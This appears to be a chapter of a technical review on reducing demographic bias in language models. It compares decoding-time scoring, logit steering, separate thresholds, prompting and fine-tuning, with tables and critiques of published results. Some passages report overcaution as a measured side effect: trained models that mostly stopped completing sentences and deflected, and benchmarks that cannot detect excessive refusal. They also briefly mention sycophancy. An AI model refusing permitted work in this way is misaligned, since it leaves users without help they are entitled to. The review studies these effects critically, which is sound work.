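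A model that can infer an attribute does not necessarily use it. *Beyond the Name* (2026) examines 41,717 comparisons in which open-weight models had to choose between two CVs. The forced choice produced a selection-rate ratio of 0.39, far below the four-fifths threshold, but the position and format of the CVs caused this, not discrimination. A test of whether redaction worked should at least show the model each pair in both orders.

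### Generating several answers and keeping the best

Another text-only method is to generate several candidates and use a separate scorer to choose among them. Raheem (2026), in *Decoding-Time Debiasing via Process Reward Models*, applied this to single words. A process reward model scores each step of an answer instead of only the finished answer. Raheem used a prompted GPT-4o-mini rather than training one. It rated every candidate word from 0 to 1 for fairness and for fluency, and the program kept the word with the highest weighted average. In an alternative scheme, the scorer explained what was wrong with a word and the model proposed a new one.

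The table shows the average fairness scores on 100 English sentences with a missing word.

| Model | No correction | Best of eight | Critique and revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.92 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.92 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.87 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.88 |

Choosing the best of eight candidate answers did not reduce bias in the three small models, because the candidates were often nearly identical and a scorer can pick a fair answer only if the model produces one.

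The high scores for revision are weaker evidence than they look, because the same scorer guided the revisions and graded the results. The program kept revising until a word scored at least 0.8 or it had made five attempts, so a high average was almost guaranteed. The scorer also gave 1.0 to a text that called a surgeon "her" and 0.3 to one that said "him". A model that made every surgeon a woman would score very well, although it would be biased by a standard of equal treatment.

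The number of calls depends on how often the scorer intervenes. When GPT-4o-mini wrote 20-word texts, choosing among three candidates took 3 calls to the model and 1.65 to the scorer for each word, or about 93 calls per text. Revision took 1.08 calls to the model and 1.15 to the scorer for each word, or about 45 per text. An ordinary request returns all twenty words in one call. Someone who runs the model can read the candidates from a single set of token probabilities, which avoids the extra calls to the model but not those to the scorer. The benefit was also smaller for whole texts, where revision raised the fairness score from 0.46 to about 0.64. In the small models, correcting one word at a time made the text much less coherent.

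Scoring whole lines of reasoning avoids that damage. In *Guiding LLM Decision-Making with Fairness Reward Models*, Hall, Subbiah and colleagues (2025) had a model reason through each decision 32 times. A small scorer, trained on 255,000 reasoning steps that GPT-4o-mini had labelled as biased or unbiased, rated every step. They then took a weighted vote across the 32 lines of reasoning, with each weight proportional to e^(r/τ), where r is the line's average score and τ controls how much fairness counts. In one criminal case, reasoning that treated the defendant's race as neutral scored 0.93 and reasoning that cited it as a risk scored 0.70. At τ = 0.2, the neutral reasoning had 3.2 times the weight of the other.

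In predictions of reoffending, this shrank the gap in false positives between Black and White defendants by 25 to 75 per cent without loss of accuracy. An instruction to avoid bias also narrowed some gaps across the tasks, but it substantially reduced accuracy. However, the scorer penalises any mention of a group statistic, even when the reasoning then sets it aside, and in one case it rated such reasoning no higher than reasoning that relied on race. It also cannot detect a bias that the reasoning never mentions, as in Claude 4 Sonnet's hiring decisions.

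### Steering a large model with two small ones

Before a model picks a token, it gives every candidate a score. The probability of a token is e raised to its score, divided by the sum of the same quantity over all tokens. If "he" scores 2.0 and "she" 1.0, and nothing else is likely, their probabilities are 73 and 27 per cent. Lowering "he" by 0.5 and raising "she" by 0.5 gives both a score of 1.5 and a probability of 50 per cent.

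Those shifts can come from other, much smaller models. Tong, Zemour and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Resource Efficient and Interpretable Bias Mitigation in Large Language Models*, adapted an older method against toxic language. They fine-tuned one copy of a small model on stereotyped sentences and another on sentences that reverse the stereotypes, then calculated

z_new = z + α(z₊ − z₋)

Here z is the large model's score for a token, z₊ is the anti-biased model's and z₋ is the biased model's. If the anti-biased model gives "he" a score of 1.2 and the biased model gives it 1.7, the difference is −0.5, as in the example with α = 1. The subtraction largely cancels what the small models have in common, such as their grammar. Only the small models are trained, so the large model needs only to supply its scores. Log-probabilities work just as well, because they differ from the scores by the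 same amount for every token.

Tong and colleagues steered Llama 3.2 3B with two versions of the 1B model. Training these took about 5 minutes on a few hundred sentences each, compared with 20 minutes for fine-tuning the larger model directly. The table compares the original, directly fine-tuned and steered models by stereotype score and Hellinger distance (multiplied by 100). A stereotype score of 50 is ideal. The Hellinger distance measures how much a model's next-word predictions differ between groups, so lower is better.

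| Bias | Stereotype score: original | Fine-tuned | Steered | Distance: original | Fine-tuned | Steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 67.3 | 62.9 | 62.4 | 19.4 | 15.4 | 25.8 |
| Race | 63.9 | 61.4 | 51.4 | 10.0 | 8.1 | 28.3 |
| Religion | 62.8 | 52.3 | 56.1 | 10.1 | 9.7 | 23.6 |

Steering brought the stereotype score closer to 50 in every case, but it also made the model's predictions differ more between groups. For race, the difference nearly tripled. This increase is hard to dismiss because measuring the difference is closer to a matched-pair test, although Tong and colleagues consider the stereotype score the better guide. On StereoSet, the steered model also chose meaningless words more often, whereas direct fine-tuning did little or no harm.

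The training sentences may be part of the problem. They came from Reddit, and one of the "anti-stereotyped" ones describes a female programmer as "probably cute". Each result also comes from a single run on models that are small by current standards.

### Subtracting the influence of a passage

A later method needs no extra models. Xia (2025), in *Beyond Hidden-Layer Manipulation*, ran a model on a question with and without a passage that prompts a stereotype, and combined the two sets of scores:

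z_new = z_with − γ(z_with − z_without)

At γ = 0 the passage has its full effect, and at γ = 1 the formula gives the scores the model would produce without the passage. Deleting the passage gives the same scores with less computation. On StereoSet, Llama 3.1 8B chose the stereotyped answer 61.5 per cent of the time with the passage and 18.5 per cent without it. Xia reports 31.7 per cent for the formula at γ = 1, which should be close to 18.5 per cent, and does not explain the difference. At γ = 2 the model chose the stereotyped answer only 16.5 per cent of the time, but a fifth of its answers were unrelated to the question.

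Xia's second method penalises mainly the tokens related to the passage. It reached 23.4 per cent with fewer unrelated answers, which is still worse than deletion. It also needs access to the weights because it reads the model's inner layers.

The formula could be more useful where a passage should have some influence. Suppose a user's suggestion raises a model's probability for B from 50 to 95 per cent, when 70 per cent would be justified. The log-odds rise by 2.94 instead of 0.85, so γ should be about 0.71. Xia did not test this use, and a developer would need data on how often users are right.

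### Which services still provide the probabilities

Correcting a whole text this way requires the scores of the candidate tokens at every step and control over which token comes next. Anyone running an open-weight model has both. If a closed model returns the scores of its 20 most likely tokens, a customer could in principle correct those scores, choose a token and send the extended text back, but this takes a separate request for every token. Steering with small models also requires them to share the large model's vocabulary. For closed models, these methods are therefore practical mainly for one-word decisions.

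Even token probabilities are becoming harder to get. Google introduced them for Gemini on its Vertex AI service in July 2025 (Dong, 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*). According to an error message quoted in a later post on Google's developer forum, *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, the Pro models no longer support them. J_Kvt, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, found them missing from Gemini 3.6 Flash as well, though Gemini 2.5 Flash still returned them.

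GPT-6 provides probabilities only with reasoning off, a restriction OpenAI already applied to its predecessors. According to *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, those models also returned an empty list of probabilities when the answer had to follow a fixed data format, which many companies would use to automate decisions.

### Different thresholds for different groups

For yes-or-no decisions, a company can leave the model unchanged and adjust the threshold, which is the lowest probability of "yes" that the company accepts. Suppose a model gives five applicants from group A probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, and five from group B probabilities of 0.8, 0.6, 0.5, 0.45 and 0.3. A threshold of 0.55 accepts four people from A and two from B. Lowering it to 0.43 for group B only accepts four from each.

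Separate thresholds can equalise selection rates, but they treat equally rated people differently. The applicant from A with a score of 0.5 is rejected, while the one from B with the same score is accepted. This objection is weaker if the scores themselves are biased. If a model rates identical CVs 0.4 lower in log-odds when they have a woman's name, a threshold of 0.40 for women and 0.50 for men restores equal treatment, although removing the name would usually be simpler.

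In the United States, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers from using different cutoff scores on employment tests because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. If a court counted a model's rating as such a test, an employer could not use separate thresholds to meet the four-fifths rule. European data protection law also restricts the use of data on ethnicity, which a company would need in order to set the thresholds. According to *Fairness Theatre* (McConvey, Zhai and colleagues, 2026), Canadian law is more permissive and allows the use of demographic data to promote equity.

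In *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box*, Xian, Wan and Zhao (2025) offer a version that does not ask applicants for their group. They prompt a model such as GPT-4o for the probability of the outcome and of each group, for example by asking what race a person with a given job and education is likely to be. A small classifier then learns from labelled examples how to combine these probabilities into decisions that satisfy a chosen fairness standard. Including the group probabilities usually improved the results, but in some tests on three of the five datasets it made no difference or made them slightly worse. On one dataset, the method beat classifiers trained on the raw data or the model's activations when there were fewer than 1,000 labelled examples.

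Xian and colleagues call this setting "attribute-blind" because the system never receives the applicant's recorded group. But it estimates the group, and an applicant who objects to being judged by race may object just as much when the system estimates their race as when it uses a record.

Adjusting decisions can also fail to reduce the gaps between groups that it targets. McConvey and colleagues tested six such methods on a replica of a model that predicts which students will complete their programmes at an Ontario college, treating the replica as inaccessible. The original is not a language model, but a vendor controls it, so the college is in a similar position to the customer of a closed language model. On 42,138 held-out records, the methods moved errors from one group to another without consistently reducing the gaps. Two of them assumed that the smaller group was disadvantaged, and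 so favoured groups that were already ahead.

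## Training and prompting compared on the same models

Most of the experiments described so far used either prompts or training, each with its own models and tests, so it is hard to say which works better. Three studies tried both on the same models. Prompts worked better in two and training worked better in the third, but much of the difference comes from what the researchers trained on and how they scored the answers.

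### Four prompts against four training methods

The broadest comparison is *BiasFreeBench*, in which Xu and colleagues tested four prompts.

- **Warning:** a line after the question tells the model to beware of a type of bias, such as age bias.
- **Reasoning:** the model has to think step by step about how to answer without stereotyping.
- **Self-revision:** the model answers, and a second message asks it to recheck the answer, remove any bias and answer again.
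- **Prompt rewriting:** the model rewrites the question to avoid a biased answer, then answers the new version in a fresh conversation.

The training methods were SFT, DPO, subtracting a task vector, and Safe RLHF, a form of reinforcement learning that scores answers separately for helpfulness and harm. All except Safe RLHF used 8,497 training examples from StereoSet. For instance, after a sentence about a physicist getting ready for work, the target answer described a young woman, and DPO used a description of an older white man as the rejected answer.

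One test used 15,678 ambiguous questions from BBQ. Xu and colleagues left out the option "not enough information", so a model could decline to choose only by giving an answer that was not listed. The other test, FairMT-Bench, scores the last reply in a five-turn conversation. The Bias-Free Score is the percentage of answers that do not follow the stereotype. On BBQ, these are answers that contradict the stereotype or decline to choose, so a model that always picks one of the two people at random scores about 50.

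The table averages the published scores of the four models on which Xu and colleagues ran all eight methods. Each model has 7 or 8 billion weights.

| Method | BBQ | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 58.0 | 68.9 |
| Warning | 66.1 | 91.4 |
| Reasoning | 81.2 | 95.1 |
| Self-revision | 75.5 | 86.5 |
| Prompt rewriting | 88.4 | 76.3 |
| SFT | 56.0 | 73.8 |
| DPO | 62.2 | 73.9 |
| Task vector | 82.8 | 74.5 |
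| Safe RLHF | 44.2 | 59.5 |

The reasoning prompt was the most dependable method. Of the seven models in the study, it ranked first for five on BBQ and for all seven on the conversations. It needs only text access, and it raised GPT-4o-mini's BBQ score from 47 to 92. Prompt rewriting did well on short questions but poorly on long conversations, where it sometimes changed the meaning. Subtracting a task vector was the only training method that did well on BBQ, but it damaged other abilities, as described earlier.

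In tests on five sizes of Qwen 2.5, prompts worked better the larger the model was, while training had about the same effect at every size.

The prompts also differ in how many tokens they use. On Llama 3.1 8B, a plain BBQ question and its answer took about 65 tokens. The warning raised this to 77, reasoning to 141 and prompt rewriting to 440. The published figure for self-revision is 101, but it seems to leave out the first question and answer, which the model has to process again in the second round. Including them brings the total to about 166.

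### What the training examples taught

Xu and colleagues conclude that prompting generally works better than training. They suggest that a model is influenced more by the text in its prompt than by what it learned earlier, and that biases are scattered across the model's weights and hard to remove. The experiment is poor evidence for these claims, though they may be true, because the training examples taught something different from what the test rewarded.

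The SFT examples trained the models to continue with the opposite of the stereotype, and none of them showed a refusal to choose. Qwen3-8B declined to choose on 25 per cent of the BBQ questions before SFT and on 2 per cent afterwards. Its Bias-Free Score fell from 50 to 40, even though the margin by which stereotyped answers outnumbered the opposite answers shrank slightly, from 24 percentage points to 21. With the reasoning prompt, the same model declined to choose on 87 per cent of the questions.

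The score also does not measure excessive caution. Xu and colleagues left out the BBQ questions whose text contains the answer, so a model that declined every question would score 100. They tested general abilities only after training, so the side effects of the prompts are unknown. The main table gives Mistral 7B a BBQ score of 81 after SFT, but another table gives 41 for what appears to be the same run.

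DPO carried over to other types of bias better than SFT. DPO on only the examples about gender worked about as well across BBQ's nine types of bias as DPO on all the examples, while SFT worked best with the full range. But DPO on all the examples raised Llama's BBQ score by only 6 points, and almost every SFT or DPO run on Qwen 2.5 7B lowered the score.

### Guided self-revision

A more specific instruction might help a model revise its answers. *Debias It Yourself* (Raj, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) turns each of five techniques that psychologists use to reduce prejudice in people into a three-step procedure. The model can replace the stereotype with a fairer statement, imagine someone who contradicts it, look for facts about the individual, take that person's perspective, or recall a good experience with a member of the stereotyped group. For the last technique, the training answers contain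 invented memories of colleagues.

The researchers gave the models the procedures in three ways: as an instruction in the prompt, with or without a worked example; through training; and as a guide for revising a first answer. For training, they used Llama 3.3 70B to write 67,500 pairs, each with a biased statement and a three-step correction. For each training run, they took 500 of these pairs, added 100 ordinary instructions, held back a fifth of the total and updated LoRA matrices 90 times.

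Raj and colleagues used five tests: CrowS-Pairs, StereoSet, BBQ, WinoBias and WinoGender, another test of pronouns and occupations. The table gives the average distance between their published scores and the unbiased value, in percentage points, for the versions without a worked example.

| Model | Original | Instruction | Training | Revision | Training and revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.1 | 9.8 | 14.5 | 7.7 | 6.3 |
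| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.3 | 6.7 | 11.0 | 4.0 | 5.2 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 7.8 | 7.8 | 7.1 | 1.7 | 2.6 |

Revision alone and revision with training took the top two places on every model, ahead of eleven earlier methods. Training alone helped a little on two models and made the largest one slightly worse. Adding training to revision helped only the smallest model.

This comparison is only weak evidence of how well training can work in general. Each model here learned from 480 examples, while Chua and colleagues used 10,000 for consistency training and Perplexity used 40,000 prompts to correct R1. The training answers were also short essays, while the tests compared the probabilities the models gave to sentences or answer options.

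The revision scores may also somewhat overstate how well revision works. For CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, the researchers calculated the sentence probabilities directly after an instruction to remove bias, so the scores may measure how well the model follows that instruction more than its usual preferences. Such instructions can also overcorrect: when the prompt included a worked example, Llama 3.1 8B preferred the stereotyped sentence in only 21 per cent of the CrowS-Pairs sentence pairs, further from the ideal of 50 than the original 65 per cent.

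Results were weaker when Llama 3.1 8B wrote freely. An automatic classifier rated 10.7 per cent of its original descriptions of people as negative, and 10.3 per cent after revision. The overall rate changed little because negative descriptions fell from 20.9 to 13.1 per cent when the prompt was about how others regarded a person, but rose from 0.5 to 7.5 per cent when it was about the person's work.

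In a test of 50 other sentences, training combined with revision cut a harm score from 0.96 to 0.10 on a scale of 0 to 6. But the score for refusing or deflecting rose from 0.10 to 1.94 out of 2, because the model had mostly stopped completing the sentences. At least for this combination, the result is evidence against the paper's suggestion that its methods change how a model responds to stereotypes instead of suppressing its output.

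Revision runs the model twice for each question, so it doubles the time. On Llama 3.1 8B, the average time rose from 2.72 to 5.47 seconds. Training adds no time to later answers.

The methods also reduced types of bias that were absent from the training examples, but not by much. Training on examples about gender alone reduced other types of bias by up to 14.8 per cent. All five techniques reduced bias on average, and recalling a good experience reduced it most.

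### When self-correction lowered the scores

*Self-Debias* (Feng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) asked four models, without further training, to review their own first answers for bias and write better ones. The average score over eight tests fell in every model, by 9.5 points in Llama 3.1 8B (from 52.3 to 42.8) and by 13.5 in Qwen3-8B.

The whole drop in Llama's overall average after self-correction came from the five tests that are not mainly about stereotypes. The eight tests include school science, mathematics and three yes-or-no tasks, such as predicting from census data whether someone earned more than $50,000. On the three tests that are mainly about stereotypes (BBQ, CrowS-Pairs and UnQover), Llama's average was 52.5 before self-correction and 53.0 after it, although its BBQ score fell by 20 points and its UnQover score rose by 24.

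The yes-or-no scores also seem to reflect missing answers more than wrong ones. Llama's score on the income task fell from 21.6 to 6.9 per cent, when random guessing would give about 50. Many of its answers were probably refusals or in a form that the grading program could not read. In one of the paper's own examples, a model correctly worked out that a pupil needed 35 right answers, but the program took its answer to be 7, from the words "7th grade".

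Raj and colleagues avoided this problem on their main tests by comparing the probabilities of the listed options, so the model could not refuse or use the wrong format. This difference in scoring probably explains more of the disagreement than the wording of the prompts does. Both studies told the model to remove bias from its first answer, though Raj and colleagues also gave it a procedure to follow.

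Feng and colleagues also ran a harsher test, in which they forced the models to begin their reasoning with a biased sentence. The models wrote objections, with words such as "wait" or "but", in 12 to 33 per cent of cases, yet usually still reached the biased conclusion. Asking for a correction afterwards made the results worse. This shows that a biased opening is hard to recover from. The 9.5-point drop came from a different experiment, in which the models reviewed answers they had written freely.

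### Training a model to correct itself

The remedy in the same paper is to train the ability to self-correct, in three stages.

1. SFT uses 10,000 BBQ questions with reasoning written by GPT-4o. The model learns to give the good answer both to the question alone and after seeing a biased answer with an instruction to correct it.
2. A variant of DPO cuts a line of reasoning at a random step and trains the model to prefer a fair ending to a biased one.
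3. The model revises its answers to 5,000 unlabelled questions three times. If the last three answers agree, the final one becomes the preferred answer in further training. The researchers ran this stage twice.

The second stage also discourages the model from improving only on easy examples. Let r be the margin by which training has come to favour the fair ending over the biased one. For a batch of B examples, the evenness of the margins is

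J = (Σr)² / (B × Σr²)

J is 1 when two examples have margins of 1 and 1, and 0.5 when their margins are 2 and 0. Training adds a penalty when J is low.

The headline result, a rise in Llama's average from 52.3 to 81.5, is doubtful. Feng and colleagues report 32 scores for the trained Llama's direct answers, covering eight tests at four points in training, and 31 are identical to the trained Qwen3-8B's scores. Two different models would hardly ever match so closely, so a copying error seems likely.

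The Qwen result, a rise from 77.5 to 81.7, is safer to rely on. More than two thirds of the rise came from tests of school science and credit decisions. Qwen gained only about 2 points on each of the three stereotype tests, partly because it had started at 95 on BBQ and 97 on UnQover.

As a control, Feng and colleagues trained another copy of the model only on the good answers, with no examples of correction. It averaged 78.3 when it answered directly but 44.2 when asked to review its answers, and its BBQ score fell from 94 to 24. Training with correction examples prevented this drop. A developer who plans to combine SFT with a revision prompt therefore has to test the two together.

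### When a prompt may be enough

One possible explanation is that a prompt is enough when the model has already learned the standard but does not apply it, and that training is needed when the model cannot work out the right answer. None of the studies tested this directly.

The best evidence that the effect of self-correction depends on the answer options comes from Qwen3-8B, which appears in two of the studies. Self-revision raised its BBQ score from 50 to 91 in *BiasFreeBench*, while self-correction lowered it from 95 to 91 in the test by Feng and colleagues. The scores are not strictly comparable, but an obvious difference is that Feng and colleagues listed "can't answer" among the options and *BiasFreeBench* did not. The model nearly always chose correctly without help when it had that option, but otherwise it often guessed until a prompt said it could decline.

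The forecasting result fits the other half of the explanation, because the warning about extrapolation did not include how much of each movement would last, which Qwen3-32B learned from fine-tuning. Gao and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which telling ChatGPT-4 to adopt a role had a negligible effect on its extrapolation of share returns, and another in which prompts to be rational modestly reduced biases in some settings.

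There is also evidence against the explanation. Qwen3-32B might have been able to calculate the forecasts if it had first estimated the persistence, which nobody asked it to do. The hiring results are a more serious problem for the explanation. Models can state that race should not matter, and they can apply that standard in the sense that they give a usable decision when the name is missing. Yet instructions against discrimination failed in Karvonen and Marks's realistic prompts.

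A better version of the explanation may be that a prompt works when the fault is visible in a single answer. If a text doesn't say who is bad with technology and the model names the grandfather, it can find the mistake by rereading its answer. But bias in rejecting a job application shows only in comparison with the same application under another name, which the model has not seen. If this is right, self-revision should do little to reduce the effect of names on hiring decisions, however good the instructions are. Training, unlike prompting, can use both versions of the application.

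Even then, training may not carry over to a new format. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had models rate 2,019 pairs of tweets on traits such as intelligence and politeness, with each pair expressing the same meaning in Standard American English and African American English. The models rated the African American English versions less favourably, and the gap grew when both versions appeared together.

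The researchers then fine-tuned a model to give both versions the score it had given the standard one. This reduced the gap on some traits when the model rated tweets one at a time, but not consistently when it compared them side by side. A prompt against bias helped in most cases, though its effect varied from run to run.

### A worked choice for a firm that screens CVs

Suppose a firm receives 50,000 CVs a year and uses a model to decide who gets a phone interview. Its software already removes names and pronouns, but a matched-pair audit still finds a gap of 3 percentage points in interview rates between CVs worded in typically male and typically female ways. The firm counts this as bias because it wants to treat equally qualified applicants equally.

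With text-only access, a plain instruction to be fair is a weak choice, for the reasons above. The firm could instead make two calls for each CV. In the first, the model extracts qualifications and experience into a fixed form. In the second, it starts a new conversation and decides from that form alone. This keeps most of the CV's wording out of the decision, but the extraction could be biased, so the audit has to cover both steps.

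With hosted fine-tuning, the firm could write several thousand CVs in both wordings and train the model to give both versions of each CV the same decision. With full weight access, it could do the same training on an open model using LoRA, or edit the model's activations.

| | Text only | Hosted fine-tuning of a closed model | Full weights of an open model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setup | Two prompts and a set of test pairs | Test pairs and training pairs, with retraining when the base model retires | Test pairs, training pairs, hardware and engineers |
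| Cost per CV | Two calls | One call, at 1.5 times the normal price on Google's service | One run on the firm's own or rented hardware |
| What the firm can verify | The gap and the quality of decisions on the day of the test | The same, and what went into the added training | The same, and the activations, the probabilities and which exact copy made each decision |

At a hypothetical price of 1 cent per ordinary call, making two calls for each of 50,000 CVs would cost about $1,000 a year, and using the fine-tuned model would cost about $750. The $250 saving would not cover the cost of writing thousands of training pairs. At a million CVs a year, the saving would be $5,000, which would make training easier to justify.

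Measurements by Raj and colleagues give a rough idea of the computing an open model would need. Qwen3.5 27B took 2.4 hours on one A100 graphics card to process 1,000 short questions, so 50,000 would take about 120 hours, or 240 with revision. CVs are longer than those questions, but processing many at once would cut the time considerably. The training itself could cost as little as the few hundred dollars that Gao and colleagues spent. At this scale, the engineers' time would probably cost more than the computing.

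This firm should try the two-call method first, because it is cheap and can be tested within days. If the gap remains, the firm should try hosted fine-tuning next. Full weight access makes sense if the firm has to show, perhaps years later in a lawsuit, exactly which model rejected an applicant. Whichever it chooses, it should have the model assess CVs one at a time. If recruiters insist on ranking candidates side by side, both the training pairs and the audit need to use that format.

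## Checking the corrected model

A correction that works on its own test examples can still fail in use, so whoever trained the model needs to run several further checks on both the original and corrected models. Most of these checks only require sending prompts.

| Check | Failure it catches | Least access |
|---|---|---|
| New wording, tasks and types of bias | The model learned only the training format | Text only |
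| Real decisions | The bias score improves but decisions don't | Text only, plus records of real cases |
| Direction of the remaining gap | The bias has reversed | Text only |
| Other groups, refusals and abilities | Damage outside the target | Text only; token probabilities for sentence tests |
| Retests after later training | The bias has returned | Text only, at every change |
| The training data | Examples taught something unintended | The dataset; activations for the most sensitive test |

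### New wording, new tasks and new types of bias

Suppose a developer has trained a model to make equal yes-or-no interview decisions for men and women. Three tests can check the result. The first rewords the instruction. The second keeps the CVs but changes the task, for example to a score out of ten or a summary for the hiring manager. A model could pass the first test and still describe women's CVs less warmly. The third replaces gender with an attribute that was not part of the training, such as age.

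Corrections sometimes carry over to new types of bias. *A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models* (2026) describes a method that targeted only gender and race but also shifted scores for religion, nationality, social class and physical appearance. The models were small and of an older type, such as BERT. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) provide newer evidence in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They had AI agents devise training methods and data to reduce ten faults, including sycophancy. The best methods significantly reduced the faults and also improved results on a benchmark that the agents had not trained against.

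### Whether a better bias score means fairer decisions

A model may stop associating poverty with women when asked about it but still treat women's loan applications differently. Researchers call the first kind of bias intrinsic and the second extrinsic. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues reported in 2020 that measures of the two did not reliably correlate, and Tokpo and colleagues also questioned the link in 2023.

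Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Meets Extrinsic Fairness*, tested the link again on three open models with 2 to 8 billion weights. They asked questions such as "Who are wealthy?" and compared the probabilities of answers such as "men" and "women". Then, in a step they call unlearning, they fine-tuned the models with a four-part loss. One part made the stereotyped answer less likely, another made the opposite answer more likely, a third penalised any difference between the two probabilities, and the last kept the model close to its original behaviour on unrelated questions.

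On the poverty questions, the gap between the two answers fell from 56 to 6 percentage points in Llama 3.1 8B. The paper's headline figure, a 94.9 per cent reduction in Phi-3, is less reliable because it is based on an original gap of 56.5 points, but the probabilities printed beside it differ by only 41.8. On the wealth questions, Phi-3's printed probabilities imply that its gap grew from about 1 point to 14.

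Arzaghi and colleagues then used the models to predict employment, income and credit risk from real records, which they turned into sentences such as "sex is male. age is 27". In one arrangement, the language model only converted each record into a list of numbers (an embedding), and a simple statistical model made the prediction. In the other, they fine-tuned the language model with LoRA to answer yes or no. They also tried adding a copy of every training record with the sex swapped. The table shows the difference between men's and women's predicted employment rates, in percentage points.

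| Model and use | Original | Swapped copies | Unlearning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, embedding | 8.4 | 8.0 | 7.1 | 1.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B, embedding | 7.1 | 6.1 | 5.4 | 1.4 |
| Phi-3 Mini, embedding | 7.5 | 7.3 | 6.3 | 1.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, yes or no | 5.1 | 4.9 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B, yes or no | 4.7 | 4.3 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Phi-3 Mini, yes or no | 7.5 | 7.4 | 7.3 | 7.4 |

Unlearning alone removed about nine tenths of Llama's gap on the poverty questions but made little difference to the predictions, cutting its employment gap by only 15 per cent when it supplied embeddings. The abstract's "up to 82%" is the drop from 8.0 points with swapped copies alone to 1.4 points with swapped copies and unlearning together. That combined effect is large and appears in all three models, but only when they supply embeddings, and the reason is unclear.

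The other two datasets gave weaker results. The income gap in the embedding arrangement fell only slightly in Llama, from 30.2 to 29.9 points. On credit risk, unlearning more than doubled the gap in Llama's yes-or-no answers, from 5.0 to 11.8 points, though that dataset is small, so the result could be partly due to chance.

The two kinds of bias do seem to be linked, but too weakly and irregularly for a developer to measure one in place of the other. The developer has to measure bias in the decisions themselves. This requires only text access if the language model makes the decisions, but access to the whole system if the model only supplies input to another program that makes them.

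Arzaghi and colleagues offer one possible reason why so little effect was found in earlier research. When they left out the part of the loss that penalises differences, training could reverse the association completely, and a later classifier can use a reversed bias as easily as the original one.

### Overcorrection

Many reports give only the size of the remaining bias, which hides any change in its direction. In the study of older models, TinyBERT's stereotype score fell from 58.2 to 46.2. The new score is closer to the ideal of 50, but the model now leans towards anti-stereotyped sentences. The forecasting model also overshot on share returns. Reporting every gap with its sign is enough to reveal these reversals.

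Several studies have found that commercial models favour women, and some researchers think fine-tuning against bias is the cause. In *Surprising gender biases in GPT*, Fulgu and Capraro (2024) showed three OpenAI models, all now old, 20 pairs of sentences in the style of a schoolchild and asked who was likely to have written them. Most of the sentences contained a stereotype, such as a love of ballet or football. GPT-3.5 attributed the masculine sentences to a girl 54 per cent of the time, but the feminine ones to a boy only 5 per cent of the time. For GPT-4o, the figures were 25 and 3 per cent.

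These figures don't necessarily show that the models were resisting male stereotypes. GPT-3.5 attributed "My favorit color is blue!" to a girl all ten times, so it may have tended to invent girls whatever the sentence. Sentences with no hint of the writer's sex would have helped to distinguish these explanations, but the test contained none.

Fulgu and Capraro also asked GPT-4 whether various acts were acceptable to prevent a nuclear apocalypse, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7. Harassing a woman scored 1.0 in all 50 runs, while harassing a man averaged 3.3. In a longer scenario, violence by a woman against a man averaged 6.4 and violence by a man against a woman 1.8. But GPT-4 made no distinction by sex when asked to rank the acts by how wrong they were, so asking it directly would not have revealed the bias. Running one question dozens of times, however, provides evidence only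 about that question.

Si, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a much broader test in *Harsher on Male?*. They wrote 1,298 stories in which the narrator has behaved badly, for example by listening to a partner's private recordings, and asks for advice. Each story has two versions, one beginning "I am a man" and the other "I am a woman". Ten models answered both, and Gemini 3 Pro scored the tone of the answers.

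In the stories about relationships, all ten models put the full blame on male narrators more often than on female narrators, by an average of 23 percentage points. The gap ranged from 7.5 points in Kimi 2.5, which blamed nearly everyone, to 37.4 in Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro. GPT-5.4 fully blamed 90 per cent of the men and 68 per cent of the women. In stories about strangers and colleagues, the average gap was 6 points.

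The scoring is fairly reliable. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, 97.5 per cent of the gaps kept their direction, and the scores mostly agreed with those of three people who did not know the narrator's sex. But the relationship stories also change the partner from "my boyfriend" to "my girlfriend", so the models may be reacting to the victim's sex as well as the narrator's. Without results for a narrator of unstated sex, nobody can tell whether the models are too hard on men or too easy on women.

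Neither study can show that training against bias caused the asymmetry. Fulgu and Capraro argue that it did, partly because the asymmetry appeared for harassment and abuse, which feature in debates about gender equality, but not for torture. But they had no base model to test, and the same debates are also common in the pretraining text. Si and colleagues did compare a base model with later versions. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each version of Qwen3-4B put the full blame on the narrator.

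| Version | Relationships: men | Relationships: women | Public: men | Public: women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 19.3 | 11.8 | 50.6 | 40.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 40.7 | 17.0 | 43.5 | 42.0 |
| Instruct | 48.9 | 23.3 | 65.3 | 52.4 |
| Thinking | 71.5 | 33.1 | 55.5 | 48.7 |

The base model already blamed men more often. Later training at least tripled this gap in the relationship stories, but in the public stories it narrowed the gap in two versions and widened it slightly in the third. Si and colleagues write that this training often makes the language harsher towards men. For condemning words, that is true only in the relationship stories. In the public stories, the base model had the largest gap in condemning words of the four models. A base model is also hard to score as an adviser because it only continues text.

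Part of the pattern plausibly comes from human writing. *Moral judgments in online discourse are not biased by gender* compares similar stories by men and women on a Reddit forum where users judge each other's behaviour. Men received more negative judgements only in stories about friendship and relationships, where the ten models also showed their largest gaps. The agreement between the ten models is weaker evidence than it looks, because they may not be independent. A report on GenderBench, another set of tests, also finds that models treat women better, and suggests that models resemble each other because laboratories use similar methods and data, and sometimes each other's outputs.

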